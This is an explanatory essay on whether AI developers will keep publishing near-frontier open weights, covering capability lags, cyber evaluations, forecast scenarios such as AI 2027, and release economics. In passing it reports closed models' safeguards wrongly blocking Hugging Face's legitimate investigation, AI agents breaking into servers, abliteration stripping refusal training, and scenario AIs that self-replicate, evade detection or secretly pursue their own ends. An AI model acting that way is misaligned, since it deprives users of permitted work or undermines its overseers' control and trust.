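# Will AI developers keep releasing near-frontier open weights as capabilities grow?

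## What is an open-weight release, and what counts as near the frontier?

Companies that build large AI models let other people use them in two main ways. One is an API, which lets users send requests to a model running on the company's servers and get answers back. The other is to publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and hold what the model has learned, on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. A model published this way is called an open-weight model. The "frontier" means the most capable models publicly known at a given date, whoever made them.

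Publishing weights is an older practice than withholding them. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces open releases back to AlexNet, an image classifier whose makers shared its weights in 2012, and to OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months over worries that included spam and offensive output, and it later kept GPT-3 closed. By September 2026 RedMonk was tracking 96 models and counted 51 percent of them as open in some fashion. The best American models are closed, and the best open-weight models come mostly from China.

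### What a download allows

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the benefits and risks of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on private machines without sending data to the developer, train it further for a particular job, and pay only for computing. The developer cannot alter or retire that copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights.

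Hugging Face found another use for open weights in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. It first asked leading closed models to help investigate, but their safeguards misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. According to RedMonk, the company completed the investigation with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The developer gives up control in exchange for this freedom. A company that runs its model behind an API can watch for misuse, screen requests and answers, ban users, patch safeguards, and withdraw the model altogether. It can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. That copy has only what training put into the weights, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The usual method is called abliteration. According to CBS News'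 *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. It can delete its own page, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights keeps them and can pass them on. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gives this as one of his main reasons for calling strong open models riskier than closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Many of his policy opponents would agree that a release is irreversible but dispute the conclusion he draws from it.

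### Open source and restricted licences

People often wrongly call these models "open source". Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* summarises the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. For AI, it also requires the training code and enough information about the data to study how the developer built the model. The paper adds that the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Llama release weights but disclose relatively little about how they made the models. With only the weights, an outsider can run and change a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

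A developer can publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids some uses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts open-weight models into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial ones. It classes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 31B as restricted use. The press uses labels more loosely. CBS News describes Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as both open-weight and open source, whereas RedMonk says that Kimi K2's licence was not open source despite its MIT branding (the MIT licence is a standard, very permissive software licence). RedMonk's reading is more careful. It also points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis.

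### Five ways to stop

A forecast that developers will "stop" releasing open weights may mean several things, which would leave the public with very different levels of capability.

1. Withheld weights. The developer publishes nothing, or offers the model only through an API. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model in spring 2026.
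2. Delayed weights, or staged release. The weights come out after a period of limited or API-only access. Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 so that it could test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.
3. Smaller models only. The developer keeps its best model and publishes a lesser relative. Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller version of Spark, in August 2026, with the weights to follow.
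4. Altered models. The developer removes a dangerous ability before publication, for instance by keeping the relevant material out of the training data. This differs from refusal training, which leaves the ability in place under a habit of declining.
5. Restrictive licences. Anyone can download the weights, but the terms limit what they may do. Moonshot put Kimi K3 under a tighter licence than K2.

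Developers combine these approaches. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, put a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max (27 billion parameters) under a standard open-source licence and the full version (2.4 trillion) under one that restricts commercial use. Only withholding the weights keeps a model's abilities out of public reach permanently. A delay postpones public access, and a licence restrains a law-abiding company far more than a criminal who has the weights. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for American ones, if the weights appear at all. It suspects that the motive for delaying is now more often commercial than safety-related.

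Muse Glimmer is also an example of distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies often distil their own models. Google distils Gemma from Gemini, and Anthropic distils Haiku from Opus. Distilling a competitor's model generally breaks the competitor's terms of service. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this, though RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. If the accusations are true, distillation partly explains how followers keep up, since copying an ability costs much less than developing it first.

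### How far behind open models are

The usual measure of distance is the lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and the first open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as a subtraction. If an open model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored S or more, then

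lag = D − T.

GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used composite index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, so GLM-5.2 lagged by 3.4 months in time and 9 points in score. If frontier progress speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the lag in time stays the same.

In the best-documented general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind. Epoch compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Epoch had found a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

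The size of the gap depends a good deal on what counts as "not clearly better". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data and accepted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the reruns. That test is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the gap grew from four months to six. The average gap in ECI scores was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is roughly the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

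Epoch gives two reasons why the real gap may be even larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune harder for the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their most capable ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The team admits that its data are patchy, and some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies that serve degraded copies of the open models.

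General scores are a poor guide to any particular danger, so AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests matters for the question of release. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. The second was the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January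 and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The ranges are the weaker half of the evidence because there are few of them, they contain no active defenders, and a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or may just be bad at long tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns that the result does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Still, AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached nearly the same answer. It judged GLM-5.2 similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

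Newer estimates include both longer and shorter lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's update of October 2026, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber. The most recent general estimate is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. He used a different index and counted only publicly available closed models. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no stronger open model was released. A lag measured on release day will therefore nearly always be shorter than an average over every day, such as Epoch's.

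In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of tighter limits on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation. Raschka's December measurement does not support that forecast so far.

A near-frontier model is one within roughly half a year of the frontier on the measure under discussion. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro is well within that range and Amazon Ergo is barely within it. GLM-5.3 is borderline on cyber capabilities.

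### Thresholds, and when open developers have to decide

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, for example in cyberattack or in helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Companies usually write the thresholds themselves and test each new model against them before release. Crossing one means that the developer thinks ordinary precautions no longer suffice, not that harm has happened. For a closed model, the developer often responds by tightening control over who gets access. Leading closed models have crossed some of these thresholds. In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber, the top level in its scheme.

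Suppose a closed model crosses such a threshold in month 0 and the lag is four months. An open-weight model with the same ability then arrives in month 4, and its developer must decide by then whether to withhold the weights, delay their release or attach a licence. Some decisions must be made much earlier. For example, if training takes three months and safety testing takes one, a developer that wants to keep dangerous material out of the training data must decide to do so by month 0, before training begins.

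| Lag | Training begins | Testing begins | Last chance to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month −1 | month 2 | month 3 |
| 4 months | month 0 | month 3 | month 4 |
| 7 months | month 3 | month 6 | month 7 |

With a lag of three months, an open developer's last chance to remove the ability comes before anyone outside the closed company has seen a model cross the threshold. Closed developers may also reach the threshold privately well before they announce it, so the public month 0 is already late. A closed developer that misjudges in month 0 can tighten access in month 1, but an open developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

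An open model can cross a fixed capability threshold while remaining well behind the best closed model, and something close to this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later, in mid-August, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, count it as strong at the same kind of exploit-building. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its assessment needs outside support, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* provides some. It includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes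 that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 may still fall short of Mythos Preview overall, given Epoch's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag.

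## What do forecasts of advanced AI assume about open releases?

Forecasters often describe the arrival of advanced AI as a scenario, a dated story of how the next few years might go. Some scenarios don't mention what happens to open-weight models once AI can help people attack computers or build biological weapons, and the rest differ. Some writers expect companies to voluntarily stop publishing weights, some expect governments to forbid it, and some expect open models to fall so far behind the frontier that they hardly matter.

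A scenario that leaves out open models is hard to interpret, because its writer may expect them to disappear, consider them unimportant, or have run out of room.

### Open weights in AI 2027

One of the best-known scenarios is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, until autumn 2027, when the story splits into "race" and "slowdown" endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer it as a prediction, not advice, and consider the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest.

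An open-weight model appears once before the split. In early 2026, several public models match or beat Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model of late 2025, and one of them has open weights. Agent-0 took 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, about 50 times as much as GPT-4. OpenBrain responds to this competition by releasing the stronger Agent-1.

After that, nobody in the main story publishes weights or decides against publishing them. When OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, it withholds all public access, not just the weights. In China, the government starts pulling AI companies into a single DeepCent-led collective in mid-2026, and by the end of that year the members are sharing model weights with one another. A company in that position would have little reason to publish its work, though Kokotajlo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. Weights get out only through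 theft, when Chinese spies copy Agent-2 in February 2027. The security supplement, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), also concentrates on how well the leading projects can guard their weights and secrets.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain sells access in July 2027 to Agent-3-mini, a cheaper distilled version of its best model. An outside evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons, and it becomes alarmingly good at instructing amateurs in how to make them. The American government believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. For now they can't do much with the model, because it runs on OpenBrain's servers and resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals). A footnote adds that OpenBrain had already kept such data out of the model's training, but that anyone able to retrain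 the model could collect the data from the internet and train the model on it. If this is right, filtering the training data would not make the weights of such a capable model safe to publish.

The two endings of AI 2027 contain little direct discussion of open weights. In the race ending, OpenBrain offers Agent-5 to the public in mid-2028, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. In the slowdown ending, the public gets a smaller version of the superhuman Safer-4 in May 2028. America and China then sign a treaty and, from August, convert their chip factories to make chips that run only treaty-compliant AIs. That ending has no announced ban on open models, but an ordinary downloaded model presumably would not run on the new chips.

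Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, predicts in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will restrict open source unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train their models to hack.

### Other scenarios, and a critic

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the clearest prediction that open models would fall increasingly far behind closed ones. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he granted that open models were good at the time but expected this to change "fairly dramatically in the next couple years" because leading companies had stopped publishing their advances.

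The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took a different view in one of the scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures*. CFG arranges its scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how few actors control its development. In that scenario, "Plateau", a shortage of training data slows progress in 2026 and American investment stalls. Europe then builds on open-source work, and by 2027 the important models are small, cheap ones that people run locally. Open releases continue in this scenario, and they matter more because frontier progress has slowed.

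The main criticism on this point came from Andrew Dickson's LessWrong post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, which argues that *Situational Awareness*, AI 2027 and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* all ignore or badly downplay open models. Dickson would have accepted an explanation of why open models disappear, or of how governments manage to regulate them worldwide within a few years, but he found neither. He is wrong that AI 2027 doesn't mention open models at all, because a passage about early 2026 does, but his criticism holds for the rest of the main story.

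Dickson made the same objection in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* about Dario Amodei's essay of nearly 20,000 words on the next one to five years of AI risk. Amodei never mentions open models in the essay. He has elsewhere called strong open models riskier than closed ones, so he didn't leave them out because he thought them harmless.

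| Text | What it contains on open weights | Assumption | Stated or inferred | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Closed models pull away from open ones | Too far behind | Stated | 2024–2026 |
| AI 2027, main story | An open model matches Agent-0, and none appears later | Silent | Inferred | After early 2026 |
| AI 2027, main story | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house | Companies withdraw | Stated for the leader only | January 2027 |
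| AI 2027, slowdown ending | New chips run only treaty-compliant AIs | Governments forbid | Inferred | From August 2028 |
| *My Takeaways From AI 2027* | Restrictions follow once AI masters hacking | Governments forbid | Stated, with an exception | None given |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Dickson | A minor lab might publish the equal of a February 2027 model | Too far behind | Stated, tentatively | 2028 |
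| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* | Nothing, according to Dickson | Silent | Inferred | None |
| CFG, "Plateau" | Europe builds on open-source gains | Open releases continue | Stated | 2026–2027 |

### Why companies might withdraw

A company with a dangerous or very valuable model may gain more from keeping it than from publishing it. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has both motives for withholding Agent-2. Its safety team finds that the model could perhaps break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. But AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, and a footnote gives a more commercial explanation. OpenBrain is still getting large improvements from further training and wants the model for its own research, so it has no particular reason to launch a product. A delay of a few months between internal results and release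 is normal in any case.

This explains the behaviour of a leader much better than that of a follower. In the same story, trailing American companies release models in July 2027 that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, while they lobby the government to slow OpenBrain down. A company six months behind has fewer secrets worth keeping and needs users more. Near-frontier open weights would disappear by this route alone only if every capable developer withheld its weights, since a single release makes them available to everyone.

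Kokotajlo relies on some restraint of this kind. In the comments under Dickson's post, he allowed that "some minor lab somewhere" might publish a model in 2028 that matched one from February 2027, but called this far from guaranteed, given the obvious risks. As evidence against such restraint, Dickson wrote that Meta was "extremely ideologically committed" to open release and that OpenAI was about to return to it. Within about a year, Meta had launched its best model closed, contrary to Dickson's example, while OpenAI did publish gpt-oss, which a forecast of universal restraint would have missed.

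### Why governments might forbid it

Alexander's prediction depends on AI mastering hacking before it masters the production of biological weapons, which is the order he expects. Governments would then face hard security questions early, and might have rules in place by the time AI became useful for bioweapons. Open-source developers could escape the restrictions only by guaranteeing that nobody can retrain their models to hack. If the AI 2027 footnote on biological data also applies to hacking, that guarantee looks very hard to give, because anyone with the weights can supply whatever training data the developer removed.

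Alexander's claim doesn't appear in the plot. In February 2027, American officials learn that Agent-2 is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans and that OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, so they tighten OpenBrain's security requirements. After Agent-2's weights are stolen, they add military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and by August they have strengthened chip export controls and wiretapped employees. None of these measures applies to published weights. The likeliest reason is that no open model has reached the same level by then, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say so.

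A national ban would also not stop foreign releases. The treaty chips in the slowdown ending address this because they work through hardware rather than developers' promises. The two countries don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the computing power on both sides runs treaty-abiding AIs, a country that openly violated the treaty would have to fight its own infrastructure. A hobbyist with an old graphics card and an old open model could presumably carry on, so the scheme restrains new models much more than existing ones. It also needs superhuman AIs to design it, so it is a poor model for anything governments could do in the next year or two.

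One commenter under Dickson's post compared open models with nuclear weapons. Countries can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriching uranium is hard to hide, as are training runs that cost billions of dollars. But the commenter pointed to a model with 1.8 billion parameters that became competitive with frontier models on high-school maths after $4,500 of further training, though it remained very poor at nearly everything else. Governments can watch data centres if dangerous abilities need enormous training runs, but if people can add those abilities cheaply to weights that are already public, governments would have to stop the earlier release or police thousands of small users.

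Governments also have no agreed rule to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, reports that safety practices differ widely between developers and jurisdictions and that there are no commonly adopted standards. It also rejects the simple choice between open and closed models that a flat ban would impose.

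### Why open models might stop mattering

Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for expecting open models to fade. The first is that a model's quality depends heavily on how much its developer can spend on computing. The second is that nearly all algorithmic progress now happens inside leading companies that no longer publish it, so followers lose ideas they used to get from published work. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* builds on the second reason by urging AI companies to protect their weights and algorithmic secrets from foreign intelligence services. The argument holds only if those secrets stay secret and followers can neither find the same ideas themselves nor copy the results by distillation.

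*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, marks this prediction wrong, the only one of eight to get that grade. It puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, three to six months behind the closed frontier at a fraction of the price, and says DeepSeek made real advances in model design and may also have used distillation. The author runs a website that keeps the scorecard up to date and discloses that Claude helped substantially with the research and drafting, so the grade carries no special authority, but it agrees with the lags that Epoch AI and others have measured.

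If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay closed, his prediction has held up. One commenter objected along these lines that open models remain far behind and that investors clearly believe closed companies have a durable advantage. The scorecard's author answered that a company can stay ahead even if its capabilities don't stay scarce. If anyone can download a near-frontier model a few months later, guarding the weights delays rivals but doesn't deny them the capability. This seems right to the extent that Aschenbrenner's policy conclusions depend on denying it to them. The scorecard's author would reopen the verdict if the gap between open and closed models exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

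Kokotajlo also argues that AI will speed up AI research so much that even a short lag will leave open models far behind. When Dickson put the lag at about a year, following Epoch's estimate at the time, Kokotajlo replied that "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance".

The mathematics behind this is simple. Kokotajlo and colleagues use an "AI R&D progress multiplier", here called m, for the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that a company makes in one week with AI's help. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which in the scenario keeps growing at its normal rate. Total progress then runs at roughly

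s = (m + 1) / 2

times its ordinary pace. If an open copy of a model arrives L months after the original, the frontier has meanwhile moved on by about L × s months of ordinary progress. The multipliers below come from AI 2027, and the rest is arithmetic.

| Date in the scenario | m | s | Frontier's advance during a 4-month lag | Frontier's advance during a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 5 months | 15 months |
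| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 22 months | 5.5 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 8.5 years | 25.5 years |

The last row assumes that the pace holds for the whole lag, which it might not. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns to cut short any period of extreme speed. They also warn that progress after 2026 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe, and in July 2025 they pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half. Dickson asked Kokotajlo for a survey or a formal paper showing that a one-year lag means irrelevance. Kokotajlo cited his own group's research on how fast AI would improve, and said he wouldn't trust a survey because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. So the claim rests on one group's model of a speed-up that nobody has observed at anywhere near that scale.

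Public releases can also understate the gap, as Epoch noted. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025 and was competitive with OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier. But OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something comparable in-house well before the launch, so the true gap was wider than a month. If leading companies keep their best models to themselves, as OpenBrain does, this hidden part of the gap grows.

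### Behind, but still dangerous

GLM-5.3's hacking abilities already show that a model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Dickson made a similar point about biological weapons, using the plot of AI 2027. In February 2028 of that scenario, a model called Safer-3 can offer plans for building and releasing a "mirror life" organism, made from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lag by a year, anyone could download a model that does the same by February 2029. Dickson also asked how a rogue AI could terrify everyone in 2027 but not deserve a mention when the public has its equal in 2028.

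Kokotajlo answered, while stressing that he was not confident, that by 2028 superintelligent AIs would be at work throughout the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence systems, they would probably find a terrorist group before it could finish a weapon, and they would know how to stop mirror life or limit the damage. For 2025 to 2027, he argued that open models would not be good enough to build a supervirus alone and that few groups want one. He said his view depended on the second point, and that he would worry a lot more if shown ten groups that wanted such a weapon and lacked only the knowledge a model could provide. He did not share Dickson's worry about drone assassinations, because people can already fly drones by hand and any AI on board would be a tiny image-recognition model.

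The answer about 2028 depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the scenario, Agent-3-mini becomes public in July 2027, when the government already thinks its weights could end civilisation in the wrong hands. With a twelve-month lag, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in July 2028, when the superintelligent defenders are in place. With the four-month lag that Epoch measured in 2026, it would arrive in November 2027, when Agent-5 has only just started work inside OpenBrain. Agent-5 doesn't reach the wider economy until 2028, so Kokotajlo's defence would come several months too late unless nobody publishes such a model or the lag grows as research speeds up.

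It also depends on the defending AIs being on humanity's side. In the race ending, Agent-5 is secretly working for its own ends, and would presumably stop a bioterrorist only while that suited it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had more confidence in weaker AIs in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which humanity faces either utopia or annihilation by 2030. He argued that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by then, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against disease in the same time. He also suggested more speculative protections, including air filters inside the body and an automatic process that tunes a person's immune system as soon as a new pathogen is detected.

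Buterin's argument depends on ordinary people and smaller countries having access to the second-strongest AI, and open weights are one way to provide it. He thinks the spread of strong models helps protect people, whereas Dickson fears it will arm too many of them, and Kokotajlo expects the leader's AIs to protect everyone else. Buterin's plan works only if the second-strongest AI stays fairly close to the strongest and somebody installs the defensive equipment in time. A strong AI could quickly work out how to filter a building's air, but equipping millions of buildings takes factories and labour, although Buterin could fairly reply that AI 2027 gives its leading AI both. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong two days after it appeared, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, to comment on it passage by passage.

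Slower progress would weaken Kokotajlo's case further, and Dickson argued that open models may be more dangerous if leading companies slow down. The companies would have longer to make their systems safe, but the world would also wait longer for the superintelligent defenders while open models kept improving. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a July 2026 report that calls for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, with several companies in several countries moving towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If the limits applied only to frontier companies, open developers a few months behind would have ample time to catch up, so a deal of that length would have to cover open releases too.

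### What the forecasters have put numbers on

Metaculus (a forecasting website), the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027) appear to have published no probability that bears directly on whether near-frontier open releases will continue. Their headline forecasts concern when advanced AI will arrive. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in Metaculus's February 2026 update, about 2,000 forecasters gave AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Those dates matter to the argument that open models will become irrelevant, because if AGI comes in 2033, open developers will have years to publish dangerous models before superintelligences exist to contain them.

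## Why do companies give model weights away, and when does it stop paying?

Open developers will release weights through those years only if somebody pays for the models. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts at the company's 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk, which reports the remark, sees open weights as a tactic that supports some other business. A year later, Amazon's own Ergo was the leading American open-weight model. That may be consistent with Garman's remark, since Ergo may have cost much less than billions, and Amazon rents out the computers that people run such models on.

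### What a company gets in return

Most open releases by large companies help to sell something else. Products that people use together, like printers and ink, are complements, and when one gets cheaper people buy more of the other. Running a model takes chips, and many users also need a cloud provider, so companies that sell chips or cloud computing gain when good models are free. Nvidia can pay for its Nemotron models out of its hardware margins. IBM earns money from consulting and software around its Granite models, and RedMonk thinks Google and Alibaba use their open models partly to bring in cloud customers. Google and Meta also have advertising businesses profitable enough to fund model development.

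Google had already done something similar with software. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), it built TensorFlow, its free machine learning toolkit, to work easily with the Tensor Processing Units it rents out through its cloud. What developers built with the toolkit therefore fit easily into Google's paid services.

A company that trails the leaders has another reason to release its weights. Few customers will pay for the fifth-best API, but plenty of developers will try a free model, write tools for it and get used to it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) measured part of this effect after Meta gave researchers its first Llama model in February 2023. It compared activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between about 6,400 researchers who had worked on language models and 4,800 programmers from unrelated projects. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140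 percent relative to the programmers', depending on the method and the period. Early 2023 was a busy time in AI, so Llama may not explain the whole increase, and the rise in public code came mainly from academics. Still, Meta didn't have to pay for any of this work. Open release probably also helps with hiring, because researchers like to show what they have made, though that is harder to measure.

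A company that only wants popularity can get most of it from small models, without releasing a near-frontier one. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, found that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, while models above 100 billion account for about 1 percent. Popularity also fades, so a company that wants to keep its users has to keep releasing models. theCUBE Research warns that Meta could lose the community it built around Llama as developers turn to Alibaba's Qwen.

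Open release also shifts the cost of serving users to others. People who download a model pay for their own computing, and hosting companies supply servers for everyone else. When the French start-up Mistral released its Large 3 model, customers could get it through Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI as well as from Mistral, according to The Decoder. This lets a start-up with few chips reach customers it couldn't serve alone, but Large 3's licence doesn't require the hosts to share what those customers pay.

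Some companies also want to avoid depending on a rival. A firm that builds its products on someone else's API has to accept that supplier's prices and rules, and may lose access. Habibi cites work by Gambardella and von Hippel, who showed that customers sometimes develop an open alternative together to avoid relying on a supplier. Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument for Llama.

In July 2026, when the White House was considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted a letter against restrictions on open models. RedMonk lists Dell, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI signed a day later, but Anthropic did not. The signatures fit the companies' businesses fairly well, except in the case of OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, earns much of its money from access to its own closed models.

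### What a release costs

When a company publishes its weights, any firm with servers can sell the same model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank paper in favor of more American open releases, says that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two papers which found that open models cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed ones of equal ability. According to Mozilla figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, open models handle 20 percent of usage, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), but earn 4 percent of revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about six times as much per token as open ones.

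Closed companies can keep their prices up because customers choose models mostly on quality. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. Customers used closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of low-value work. A leading company that published its weights would lose this protection, because other hosts could sell the same model for less.

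*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) estimates that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $19 billion on applications, which leaves at most $18 billion for models and infrastructure. Anthropic took 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models and OpenAI 27 percent. Only 11 percent of business teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. A company with customers like these has a lot to lose by giving its model away, and a newcomer will struggle to win them with a slightly cheaper API.

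Rivals can also build on the weights a company publishes. They can retrain them directly, or distil the model by querying it as much as they like without risking a ban. The Manhattan Institute says leading American companies keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. It also notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

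Training costs keep rising. Habibi, using a 2023 press report, put the cost of a state-of-the-art model at tens of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at hundreds of millions. A company has already spent that money when it decides whether to publish a trained model's weights, so the cost shouldn't affect that decision. But it does affect whether the company can afford to train the next model, and a company that earns nothing from this one may have to stop training new ones.

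Finally, a developer may be held liable for harm that other people do with its model. Once the weights are public, it can't limit the damage or the lawsuits by withdrawing the model. Estimates of the cost are mostly guesswork, because courts have had little chance to decide who is liable.

### Two economic models of the choice

Habibi also built a mathematical model of the decision. It contains many software producers, for whom a language model is useful to different degrees, and one technology company that owns a share m of them. The company has a language model of quality q. Everyone can also use a free open model of lower quality, q_B. In each period the company either keeps its model closed and sells access to the producers it doesn't own, or opens it permanently. If the model stays closed, only the company's own computing improves it:

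q′ = q + ψK_A

If the company opens it, everyone's computing does:

q′ = q + ψK_A + φK_−A

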